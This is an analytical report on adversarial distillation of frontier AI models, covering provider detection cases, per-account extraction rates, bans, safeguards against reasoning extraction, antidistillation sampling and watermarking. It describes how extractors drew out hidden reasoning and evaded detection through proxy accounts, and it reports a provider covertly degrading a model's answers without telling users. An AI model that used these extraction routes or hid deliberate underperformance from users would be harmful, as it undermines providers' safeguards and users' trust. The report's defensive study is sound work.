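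The comparison in which students with exact traces outperformed those with summaries comes from OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026). According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report, the students with exact traces generally scored higher on cybersecurity benchmarks immediately after fine-tuning. After a light round of reinforcement learning, they still led when OpenAI gave the students the most computing power for reasoning, but the students with summaries were slightly ahead with less.

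This suggests that an extractor can make up for part of what a summary leaves out by training the student further, though this takes more computing. The remaining advantage at the largest budget may arise because the student can eventually solve a wider range of problems, as the work on reasoning boundaries would predict, but OpenAI's comparison did not isolate that cause.

OpenAI also found that traces from defensive security work taught skills useful for attacks. A provider therefore can't protect an offensive skill just by counting or blocking requests about attacks, because an extractor can learn part of that skill from requests the provider allows.

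### How much do Chinese laboratories owe to distillation?

US agencies call distillation the core of Chinese AI companies' strategy. Wildeford reports in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that in January 2025 the White House AI adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had built its model on knowledge distilled from OpenAI's. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote more generally that the Chinese laboratories' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models".

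Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have world-class researchers but too few advanced chips to keep up by themselves, so they have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in US export controls and distilling American models on a large scale. Anthropic also supports stricter export controls, and this explanation defends them against the objection that Chinese progress proves them useless. It has records of the distillation campaigns that outside researchers lack. Those records can show that a company collected Claude's answers, but they don't establish how much the answers improved the company's models.

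Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, makes one of the strongest opposing cases, that people have "oversold" the effect of distillation. Beren works at the AI company Zyphra, which also trains on other models' outputs. Beren argues that distilled answers mostly give a model a start, and that the large gains come later from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, when text from another model is useless and can even do harm. R1-Zero showed that the start is replaceable. A laboratory can also have its model attempt a problem many times and train on the successful attempts, although this uses more computing.

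Beren adds that American companies do something similar with people, paying experts billions of dollars through firms such as Scale and Mercor to solve problems and write down their reasoning. China has plenty of experts who could do the same work. On this view, Chinese labs distil American models because it is cheaper and more convenient than hiring people, but they could manage without it.

Part of Anthropic's evidence weakens the argument about reinforcement learning. A student model has to learn from its own attempts, but another model can supply the problems and grade the results. Anthropic says that some extractors wanted tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning, and that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers. Beren lists the variety of practice environments and the reliability of grading among the real bottlenecks, and a strong model can help with both.

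Lambert takes a position between these two. He thinks copying data from the leading model can produce large improvements in areas where a lab has no training process of its own, and he considers Anthropic's concern fair. But in Interconnects he declines to call distillation "a crucial factor" in what the Chinese labs achieve in the later stages of training. He expects it to matter less as reinforcement learning makes up more of the training.

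Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a laboratory reach similar broad abilities with several times less computing, though probably not ten times less. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If distillation cut the requirement to a quarter, a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's computing power would still have only 40% of what it needed. The evidence for "several times" is thin and indirect. For example, Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of the process. OpenAI's small models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

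The Chinese laboratories' own accounts emphasise their engineering. In the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in 2025, DeepSeek denied deliberately training its base model on OpenAI's outputs but acknowledged that the web pages it had collected contained many of them. When US officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3, outside researchers objected that there was no evidence for this, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Anthropic had already reported that Moonshot collected millions of Claude's answers, which makes the accusation plausible but doesn't show which of Kimi K3's abilities came from those answers.

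The accusations also cover only some Chinese laboratories. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, whose author visited the three that Anthropic named in February, objects to treating their conduct as that of China as a whole. Anthropic later reported on Alibaba and Zhipu too, but the list is still incomplete. News Made Clear's *Chinese developers use US AI models to train domestic systems, Reuters reports* (2026) describes a Reuters review that found Chinese developers training smaller systems on the outputs of American models, though it remained uncertain how common this is and how much it matters.

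Benchmark scores can't resolve the dispute. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a report by the US think tank SCSP, compares the best American and Chinese models on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The gap fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. SCSP believes distillation is a serious problem but acknowledges that such data alone cannot separate its effects from the laboratories' own progress.

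Other sources of American help complicate the comparison further. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage and the use of American models in research alongside distillation. They call distillation's influence "plausibly significant" and single it out partly because it is relatively fixable. The clearest test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled data, but only the laboratories could do that.

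If Beren is right that distilled answers serve mainly as a starting point, a laboratory loses little without them, but it also needs so few that a limit on volume may never affect it. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories depend on continuing extraction. If so, they probably need many answers from each new American model, and a provider can slow them down by restricting the supply.

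## What have providers caught, and how did they catch it?

A provider can block an extractor only after noticing that someone is collecting its model's answers. The Decoder reported in *Microsoft and OpenAI say they blocked suspicious accounts possibly linked to Deepseek* that Microsoft's security team saw accounts possibly linked to DeepSeek pulling large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in autumn 2024, and that the two companies blocked them. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI published more detailed reports of such cases in 2026. Some include enough figures to calculate how busy each account was, and some list the clues that led to the sender.

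### February 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 12, 2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to make Gemini write out its full reasoning instead of a summary. The prompts covered many kinds of tasks, and Google thinks the sender wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected Gemini's reasoning traces. It doesn't name the sender or say how many accounts took part. Google attributes the extraction attempts it sees to researchers and private companies worldwide, a wider group than the Chinese laboratories that Anthropic and OpenAI accuse.

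On the same day, OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek of using "obfuscated methods" to get past its defences, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). OpenAI had linked some of the accounts to DeepSeek employees. Just Security, a law and policy journal, says OpenAI told a House committee that these employees had developed code to access American models.

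Anthropic gave much more detail on February 23. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and explained why it attributed the activity to each company.

DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, at over 150,000 exchanges. Its accounts sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods, which suggested to Anthropic that DeepSeek was dividing one workload among them. Anthropic then used request metadata, the information that accompanies a prompt, to trace the accounts to particular researchers at the company.

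Moonshot's campaign of over 3.4 million exchanges was harder to recognise because it used hundreds of accounts of different types that reached Claude by different routes. The metadata from its requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax's campaign of 13 million exchanges, Anthropic relied on metadata and the computer infrastructure behind the requests, then checked the campaign's timing against MiniMax's published product plans.

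### June to September 2026

*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) recounts that in late June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models. In its September threat report, Anthropic put Alibaba's total at over 151 million exchanges between May and July, about nine times the combined total for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in its February report. To obtain the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Alibaba's software added the same instruction to each request.

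The same report attributes over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot from May to July, over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, and over 3.4 million to Zhipu in 17 days of June and July. Zhipu extracted reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 by rotating through 273 accounts in ten days. The phone maker Xiaomi sent over 400,000 requests in 20 days of March and April. Anthropic also says that MiniMax and another Chinese company, SenseTime, obtained Claude's answers through intermediaries.

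OpenAI described its own case on September 30. According to Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), an article on the news site CyberScoop, the activity began at a low level on July 1 and grew until July 24 and 25, when OpenAI counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted an extraction pattern. By July 28, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. They had exploited a flaw that let them recover reasoning OpenAI normally keeps encrypted. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw, but says other companies' models have the same weakness.

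### How much each account sent

Dividing each campaign's exchanges by its accounts shows roughly what an auditor examining one account at a time would have seen.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | 860 a day |
| Zhipu, reasoning traces | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | 280 a day |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | 13 a day |
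| Moonshot, requests forwarded from its customers | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | 6 a day |
| OpenAI's July case | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 days | 2 a day |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, February report | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | Not stated | 670 in total |

A provider that flagged any account sending more than 500 requests a day would probably catch Alibaba at its peak and miss everyone else. A limit of 200 would also catch Zhipu. To catch Xiaomi, the limit would have to be below 13 a day, which is too low for a product that people use for programming. If a coding task takes 50 exchanges, a customer would reach that limit a quarter of the way through the first task.

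Even the limit of 500 would affect honest customers. At 50 exchanges a task, 860 exchanges are about 17 tasks, which one programmer with several coding agents could complete in a day. A company that runs a customer-service chatbot might send more than that in an hour from a single account. Providers therefore need to compare an account with others of its kind. The NSA, CISA and FBI suggest looking for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, accounts with more use than their type of subscription would normally produce, and individual accounts with the traffic of a large business.

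Some of the averages in the table may understate how much each account sent. Zhipu's 280 a day covers only the exchanges in which it cleaned up reasoning traces. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in the same ten days, and if they all went through the same 273 accounts, each account averaged about 1,100 a day. OpenAI's figure includes only prompts that fitted the pattern, so those users may have sent many others.

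February's average combines very different campaigns. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, so each account averaged at least 3,400. The daily rate is also unknown, because Anthropic didn't say how long accounts lasted before they were banned. An account that sent 670 requests would average 11 a day if it lasted two months and 96 a day if it lasted one week.

A provider can also enforce a daily limit on each account by refusing requests beyond it, which forces an extractor to open more accounts. To keep up its peak rate, Alibaba would have needed 6,000 accounts with a cap of 500 requests a day per account, or 30,000 with a cap of 100. Neither number is clearly out of reach, since Anthropic found one proxy network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. But each additional account needs a payment method and an internet connection, and either may match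 one the provider has already seen.

At the lowest rates in the table, an auditor has to combine accounts to detect anything. A user who sends two suspicious prompts a day takes 50 days to send 100, while the 4,000 users in OpenAI's case together sent 100 every 18 minutes. Monitors that judged accounts separately missed almost all of Khilar's simulated campaigns, which averaged about five queries per account per day, close to the rate for Moonshot's forwarded requests.

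### Evidence from queries and from accounts

Query content helped providers detect extraction most when the request itself was unusual. Ordinary customers seldom try to make a model disclose reasoning that its provider hides, but that was the aim of the prompts sent to Gemini and of those in Alibaba's campaign and OpenAI's July case. Google reacted in real time, which suggests that it could recognise the campaign from the prompts with little other information.

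Requests for working code don't stand out in this way. MiniMax wanted Claude's skill at agentic coding, and the clues Anthropic lists for MiniMax's campaign all come from metadata, infrastructure and timing. Ordinary requests can still form a pattern in large numbers. Anthropic looks for huge volumes in a few subjects, highly repetitive prompts, and the tasks most valuable for training a model. Khilar's experiments showed that customers who run benchmarks can produce the same pattern.

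Account data helped Anthropic link accounts to one another and then to a company. Anthropic says it matched IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure in all three February campaigns, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Training queries seldom contain such information.

Some companies' engineers may have told Claude about their distillation projects while using it for engineering help. Anthropic reports facts that it could hardly have learned from training queries alone, such as which versions of Alibaba's Qwen models learned from Claude's reasoning, and why Zhipu's employees switched from one Claude model to another. It doesn't say how it found out, but Alibaba also used Claude to help build its systems for developing models, and SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor its training runs.

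Account data can also mislead an auditor, because a proxy service has many customers. Anthropic found that some of the accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and the network with more than 20,000 accounts mixed distillation with unrelated requests. A provider that links all of a proxy's accounts has identified the proxy, which may serve several extractors and many ordinary users.

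This mixing weakens the statistical advantage of pooling. In the earlier example, the provider investigated any group with at least five flags in 100 requests, and an extractor's group got about 90. If the extractor sends only 10% of a group's requests, the group still gets about nine flags, which is usually enough to trigger an investigation. At 2%, the group gets about two, and the provider probably won't investigate.

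These cases don't contradict Karchmer's theorem, because most of the clues that identified the companies came from outside the queries. The extractors also weren't covert learners. Alibaba repeated a fixed instruction in its requests, whereas a covert learner's queries would look random. The cases therefore don't show how well providers would do against an extractor whose queries blended in with ordinary ones.

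### What followed the bans

The proxy services that supply these accounts are built to survive bans. Anthropic says that when a provider closes one account, a new one takes its place. Just Security says this happens "within hours", but Anthropic's February post doesn't include that detail. Alibaba didn't have to wait for new accounts because it already had its second pool of accounts.

A case from another part of Anthropic's September report shows more clearly how quickly a banned operator can return. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave life scientists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, and worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed its traffic. The operator was back within days, and within weeks its developers were using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. The platform was built for research, not distillation,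 but it relied on the same kind of resellers.

MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The switch wasn't a response to a ban, but it shows how quickly an extractor can reorganise a campaign of millions of requests. NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies have automated such changes with software that switches to another route when a provider blocks the first.

Bans still raise an extractor's costs. If a fraudulent account costs $5 to set up, February's 24,000 accounts would have cost $120,000, or about three quarters of a cent per exchange. If Anthropic had banned each account after half as many exchanges, the cost per exchange would have doubled. An extractor with a large budget could pay that, but it would also need a supplier who could deliver twice as many accounts.

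Providers try to make extraction more expensive by banning many accounts together. Anthropic says it now tries to identify the organisation behind proxy accounts before banning them, instead of banning them one at a time. OpenAI also removes whole networks at once. 新智元 reports that OpenAI banned thousands of accounts in some weeks of 2026 and tens of thousands in others, with a marked increase in the summer. A network that loses all its accounts in one day has none to fall back on, unless its customer has kept another pool in reserve, as Alibaba did.

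But the extractor keeps collecting answers while the provider investigates. At its peak, Alibaba collected nearly 3 million exchanges a day, about 20 times what DeepSeek collected in the whole of February's campaign. In OpenAI's case, the number of suspicious users almost quadrupled in the three days before the company stopped the campaign.

How long OpenAI took to notice is less clear. Johnson writes that the company first spotted the activity on July 1, which would mean it watched for almost four weeks. But OpenAI says the "earliest observed activity" occurred in the first week of July, so it may have discovered the campaign later and then found the first traces in its records, as an offline auditor would.

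Banning by association can also affect innocent people. If OpenAI bans 20,000 accounts in a week and 1% of them are legitimate, 200 customers lose their accounts. Anthropic gives some suspicious accounts a chance to verify their identity and bans those that fail. Neither company has disclosed how many of its bans were mistakes, so outsiders can't compare their detectors with those in published experiments, for which researchers routinely report false alarms.

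### Disputed accusations

OpenAI says that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the July activity, though it isn't sure that all the activity was connected. According to Johnson, OpenAI's post includes no technical evidence or reasoning for naming Moonshot, and the company declined to give CyberScoop more information "for security reasons". CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment, but its article includes no reply.

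Anthropic's September report, which describes Moonshot exploiting a similar flaw in Claude between May and July, gives the claim some support. But Anthropic says DeepSeek used the same technique that July, so OpenAI could not identify the company from the technique alone. Outside researchers also found a similar flaw in OpenAI's models and reported it in August.

Anthropic at least names the kinds of evidence it used, such as shared payment methods and metadata that matched employees' public profiles. It has not published the metadata, so readers have to trust its statement that it attributed the campaigns with "high confidence". Both companies have a good reason for secrecy, because an extractor that learned which clue had exposed it could avoid leaving that clue again, just as the company in the twelve-thousand-request test learned from Claude's refusals.

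eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US government's allegations on September 9. The ministry said the allegations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique. The US agencies also accept that description of distillation, so defending the technique in general doesn't address their complaint about how the companies obtained access and how much they took. DeepSeek denied in *Nature* that it had deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that denial concerned the base model for R1, which DeepSeek finished long before the 2026 campaigns.

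The US agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic didn't release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until that September. Either the dates or the list must be wrong. The error is a reason not to treat the advisory as independent confirmation of every detail, though it doesn't undermine Anthropic's evidence about later campaigns.

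Anthropic, OpenAI and three US agencies have now accused Moonshot, which makes the basic charge more likely to be true. But the accusers are not fully independent. Anthropic and OpenAI share information about extractors with other companies, and Anthropic also shares it with the authorities. They also have common interests. According to 新智元, OpenAI has called on Congress to legislate and to strengthen export controls. Anthropic has long supported such controls.

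### Campaigns that nobody reported

Providers' detection rate is the number of extraction campaigns they caught divided by the number that took place. Nobody outside the companies knows how many they caught, since Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as examples of the most notable activity it has found. Even the companies don't know how many took place.

Growth in the reported figures is therefore hard to interpret. DeepSeek's total rose from 150,000 exchanges in the February report to over 12.1 million in two weeks of July. DeepSeek may have expanded its campaign, or Anthropic may have become better at recognising traffic it used to miss. The totals also count exchanges that Anthropic "observed", which may differ from the number of useful answers a company obtained. Most of Zhipu's 3 million exchanges in ten days, for example, went into cleaning up answers it already had.

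The American accounts don't fully match. NSA, CISA and FBI say that a sixth company, StepFun, distilled several Claude models between late 2025 and early 2026, but neither Anthropic's February report nor its September report mentions StepFun. The agencies also say that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The only distillation case involving a Fable model in Anthropic's September report is Zhipu's unsuccessful attempt. Anthropic may have missed these campaigns or left them out, or the agencies may be mistaken. Anthropic also accuses Xiaomi and SenseTime, which are not among the six companies the agencies name.

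A provider could estimate how many campaigns it misses from the overlap between two separate detectors, as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from the overlap between two catches. Suppose one detector looks at queries and finds 20 campaigns, while another looks at payments and finds ten, five of which the query detector also found. The query detector caught half of the campaigns that the payment detector found. If it also catches half of all campaigns, there are about 40. The two detectors found 25 between them, so they missed about 15.

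This estimate is reliable only if a campaign that escapes one detector is no more likely to escape the other. A well-funded extractor probably takes care with both its queries and its payments, and if so, the true number is higher than the estimate. A provider can also run test campaigns against itself and count how many it catches, but its staff can only test the kinds of campaign they think of.

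Claims of progress are uncertain for the same reason. Anthropic said in October that early evidence suggested its newer defences had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. That figure can cover only the extraction Anthropic knows about, unless it can also measure extraction it fails to detect.

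## Does restricting or altering answers work better than watching queries?

Anthropic credits its 90 to 99% reduction to defences that go beyond detecting extractors. In February 2026, it relied mainly on detection and was still developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in July that technology could help solve the problem. By November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both restricted what customers can do with their models' hidden reasoning.

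Database researchers similarly turned to restricting queries or altering answers when exact auditing proved slow and its refusals leaked information. A database owner could limit users to fixed groups of records or add noise to the answers. Neither method requires the owner to know who is asking or why. Model providers can also use charges, usage limits and bans to make copying a model more expensive or difficult, but only when they recognise an attempt.

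### Keeping reasoning in its own conversation

A model fixing a bug may run a test, wait for the result and then continue its earlier reasoning. The customer's program often sends the whole conversation back with each new request, including the reasoning in encrypted form. The customer can store and return this reasoning but can't read it.

The extractors in OpenAI's July case took advantage of this arrangement. They moved the reasoning out of the conversation that had produced it, then used the models themselves to recover it, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. OpenAI says they did not break its encryption, compromise a database or gain direct access to stored conversations.

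OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models therefore tie reasoning to the conversation it came from. If a customer changes an earlier message, the API discards all the reasoning that followed it. OpenAI also stops its older, less protected models from reading the reasoning of newer ones. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), Anthropic similarly restricted the transfer of reasoning between models, conversations and accounts. Customers who opened API accounts after August 31, 2026 also can't edit certain earlier parts of a conversation with compatible models.

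This kind of rule shares the main advantage of a simulatable auditor. Customers can predict when the API will discard reasoning, because that depends only on whether they changed the conversation. The provider can therefore document the rule without helping extractors get around it. The provider also doesn't need to know which accounts belong together, since the rule applies equally to one account and to 5,000.

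But the rule blocks only one way of getting the model's reasoning. The model still has access to that reasoning in the original conversation, where a customer may be able to get it to repeat some of it. To prevent that, providers need other defences, which require them to judge what a request is for.

### Anthropic's classifier, charges and bans

Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier on models including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 to identify attempts to obtain protected reasoning. In a typical two-stage design, a classifier that uses little compute checks every request, and a more thorough one examines those it flags. If the first wrongly flags 2% of legitimate requests and the second wrongly confirms 4% of those, the system blocks only 0.08% of legitimate requests. However, an extractor's request gets through if either stage misses it. If each stage catches 95% of the extraction requests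 that it examines, the two together catch about 90%.

*Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic puts its classifiers' false-positive rate below 0.1% and compares the whole system's strength to that of its protections against helping people make biological weapons. That comparison is more plausible for attempts to obtain reasoning than for distillation in general, because attempts to obtain reasoning stand out much as requests for help with a pathogen do.

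Anthropic places stricter usage limits on accounts that repeatedly try to obtain Claude's reasoning, and those accounts may lose access. Since September 24, it has also charged for some requests that it blocks before Claude responds, including suspected distillation. These charges apply only in categories where Anthropic measures a false-positive rate below 0.1%. The limits probably matter more to a large company than the charges do. If Anthropic closed each account after 20 blocked attempts, an extractor would need about 600 accounts to run 12,000 tests.

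Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, often less than two hours after a campaign began. Fast bans limit how much an extractor can collect, but at Alibaba's peak rate it would still collect almost 250,000 exchanges in two hours. Anthropic's claim about speed also covers only the campaigns it found.

### What fell by 90 to 99%

Anthropic describes the reduction as a fall in the amount of data that distillers harvest. In the same announcement, it said more specifically that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). That range equals a fall of 90% to 99%, so the two statements probably refer to the same measurement. If so, the measurement doesn't count the final answers that distillers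 still receive.

Anthropic calculated the reduction from its estimates of the reasoning tokens extracted on its own platform. Extractors have also reached Claude through other companies' cloud platforms. If some moved there, the estimate would fall even though they were still collecting reasoning.

Ten times as much reasoning gets through at 90% as at 99%. Suppose extractors had been collecting 3 million traces a day, a figure taken from Alibaba's peak number of exchanges. The table shows how long they would need to collect three amounts of data.

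| Traces wanted | Before | After a 90% fall | After a 99% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59,000 (the initial collection for *s1*) | 28 minutes | 5 hours | 2 days |
| 800,000 (the examples for R1's students) | 6 hours | 3 days | 27 days |
| 13 million (as many as MiniMax's exchanges) | 4 days | 43 days | 14 months |

A reduction of either size would hardly delay someone who wanted a small, carefully chosen dataset. But if a company needs millions of traces from each new model, a 99% reduction could mean that the model is out of date before the company has collected them.

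Anthropic says it doesn't know how long the results will last and hasn't yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around all the new protections together. This gap in the evidence is important because the companies Anthropic accuses have changed their methods before. The figure measures how much less reasoning they obtained with the methods they were using at the time, when they had faced the full set of protections only briefly.

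### OpenAI's tests

For *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, 2026, OpenAI tested its defences against six AI models that tried to extract reasoning and adapted their approach to the target's responses. These attackers had only the information an outside customer would have. The table gives their average success rates.

| Reasoning the attacker wanted | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
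|---|---|---|
| From an earlier prompt | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current prompt | 22.9% | 0.9% |

OpenAI combined several defences to get these results. It used attacks that had worked before as examples to train the model to decline questions meant to draw out its reasoning, while still answering ordinary requests for an explanation. One classifier checks the customer's input. Another checks the model's output, including the values the model sends to outside tools, because reasoning could leak there without appearing in the answer.

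How much of the improvement comes from the new safeguards is unknown, because GPT-6.2 Astra is also a newer model. OpenAI has started to add some of the safeguards to GPT-6 Astra. Repeating the test on that model would show how much those safeguards achieve by themselves.

The fall in the success rate from 54% to 0.2% still raises the number of attempts needed to obtain 1,000 traces from about 1,850 to about 500,000. Each failed attempt gives OpenAI a chance to notice the account, so the restriction also makes watching queries easier. A detector can look for accounts that keep trying to obtain reasoning, instead of having to find extractors among customers who ask ordinary questions.

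However, an average can hide a serious weakness. If 499 techniques never work and one always does, the average success rate is 0.2%, but an extractor that finds the exception can keep using it until OpenAI blocks it. The company behind the twelve-thousand-request test was looking for such exceptions. OpenAI recommends that other developers record every successful attack and retry it whenever they update their defences. This stops old weaknesses from returning, but it can't reveal a technique that nobody has tried.

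OpenAI's document gives no false-positive rate, as 日本時事新聞 points out. A company can easily lower the success rate of attacks by blocking legitimate requests too, since a model that refused every request would leak nothing. Anthropic gives a false-positive rate and OpenAI gives an attack success rate, so the two companies' defences can't be compared.

### What extractors can still collect

Both companies measured how much reasoning their models leaked, but those figures don't show how capable a student would be without that reasoning. Customers still receive the final answer, and often a summary of the reasoning. Students that Anthropic trained on summaries scored 8.6 points lower on software problems than those trained on full traces, so summaries still contain something worth copying.

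The visible output of agentic coding is especially useful for distillation. A customer who runs a coding agent sees which files the model opened, what it changed, which tests it ran and how it responded when they failed. A provider can't hide these steps when they run on the customer's computer.

Restricting answers therefore works best when honest customers don't need the part a copier wants, as with the API options that exposed a model's last layer. Exact reasoning traces are a harder case because some customers want them, though most can use the model without them. To protect the skill shown in the final answer, a provider still has to recognise the copier or accept some copying.

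OpenAI also tries to protect its answers through contract terms. Its revised usage policies, which took effect on the day it published *Combatting adversarial distillation*, forbid customers to use its models or their outputs to help build a competing model. The ban covers creating training data or tasks, grading or ranking answers, and selecting data. It also applies to people who do this work for somebody else and train no model themselves, which rules out the defense that a contractor only collected or graded answers. But OpenAI can enforce the policies only against customers it catches, so it still has to watch queries.

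### Answers that make students worse

A provider can also leave the answer visible and try to make it poor training material. Savani and co-authors (2025) proposed *antidistillation sampling*, which changes how the teacher chooses each token, favouring those that would make a student worse if it trained on them.

The provider can't see the extractor's student, so it uses a small model of its own, the *proxy*, as a stand-in. Let *L* measure how badly the proxy performs on the tasks that the provider wants to protect. For each possible next token *x*, the provider estimates h(*x*), the rate at which *L* would rise if the proxy trained on that token. The teacher then chooses *x* with a probability proportional to

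*p*(*x*) · e^(λ·h(*x*)),

where *p*(*x*) is the teacher's ordinary probability for the token and λ sets the strength of the defence. If λ is 0, the teacher writes as usual.

Calculating h(*x*) directly would mean simulating a training step for every token in the vocabulary each time the teacher generates a token. Savani and co-authors avoid this with an approximation. Before the teacher answers any queries, the provider copies the proxy and shifts the copy's parameters slightly in the direction that makes it worse at the protected tasks. If the worsened copy gives a token a higher probability than the original proxy does, training on that token pushes a student in the same direction. The difference between the two log-probabilities, divided by the size of the shift, approximates h(*x*). Each new token therefore requires only one extra calculation with each of the two small models.

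Suppose a teacher is partway through a proof and has three candidates for the next word.

| Next word | Ordinary probability | λ·h(*x*) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| so | 50% | 0 | 35% |
| therefore | 40% | 0.5 | 46% |
| but | 10% | 1 | 19% |

Writing "therefore" instead of "so" does the reader no harm. However, the teacher is now almost twice as likely to write "but", which may send the proof in the wrong direction. The method works well if many harmless substitutions mislead a student. If few do, a higher λ reduces the teacher's accuracy as well as the student's.

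In tests of small open models on math problems, Savani and co-authors found that students learned much less from the altered traces than from ordinary text of comparable accuracy. The student and the proxy came from different model families, so the provider didn't need to guess exactly which model the extractor was training. The teacher still lost some accuracy, and more as λ increased.

Later evidence is less encouraging. Javaheri and colleagues tested a defence of this general kind in 2026 and found that reinforcement learning repaired most of the damage to the student models unless the defence had also ruined the teacher model. Antidistillation sampling, unlike the noise in differential privacy, weakens only one kind of training, and an extractor can add another kind afterwards.

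The method also suits long reasoning traces better than short answers. Few substitutions in a program are harmless, because it usually has to contain particular symbols in a particular order. Anthropic and OpenAI now withhold their models' traces, so much of the text they could alter this way no longer reaches customers.

Anthropic has announced a different way of altering answers, for the separate purpose of guarding against the use of Claude Fable 5 to develop competing models. According to the company's description, quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, the safeguards limit how well Claude performs without telling the user. The methods include changing the prompt and adjusting the model's internal state or a small number of its parameters. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Willison believed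 it was the first time the company had announced interventions that users can't see.

Anthropic said at the time that its interventions against distillation would stay visible. Visible interventions are easier for an extractor to test, but they at least let a customer blocked by mistake know that something went wrong.

### Watermarks as evidence of copying

A watermark alters answers but is not meant to make them worse. In a common design, the provider uses a secret key and the last few tokens to divide the vocabulary in half, then slightly raises the scores of the tokens in one half. The division changes at every step, so readers don't notice a pattern. Someone with the key can count how often the text uses tokens from the favoured half, which make up about half of ordinary text and a larger share of watermarked text.

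Sander and co-authors (2024) showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a student can inherit this preference. With access to the student's parameters, they could detect training on watermarked text even when it made up only 5% of the training examples. A student that had seen no watermarked text had less than a one in 100,000 chance of producing a result that strong.

The test works because a small preference becomes clear over many tokens. If a student chooses favoured tokens 52% of the time, 10,000 tokens will include about 5,200 favoured ones, instead of the 5,000 expected without the preference. If the tokens are independent, an excess that large happens by chance about once in 30,000 tests. In 1,000 tokens, the same preference gives about 520 instead of 500, which happens by chance about one time in ten.

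Watermarking could help with the disputes over who copied whom. Anthropic and OpenAI base their accusations on account records that outsiders can't inspect, but many of the companies they accuse publish their models' parameters. An independent laboratory with the watermark's key could test those models for it. The provider would have to trust the laboratory, since anyone with the key could also learn to remove the watermark.

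Detecting a provider's watermark in a student model would show that the student trained on text from the provider's model, but not how its developer got the text. The developer could say, as DeepSeek did, that it had collected the text from web pages. The provider could use a separate watermark key for accounts it suspects. Finding that key's watermark in a student would be much stronger evidence of a deliberate campaign, but the provider would first have to identify the accounts.

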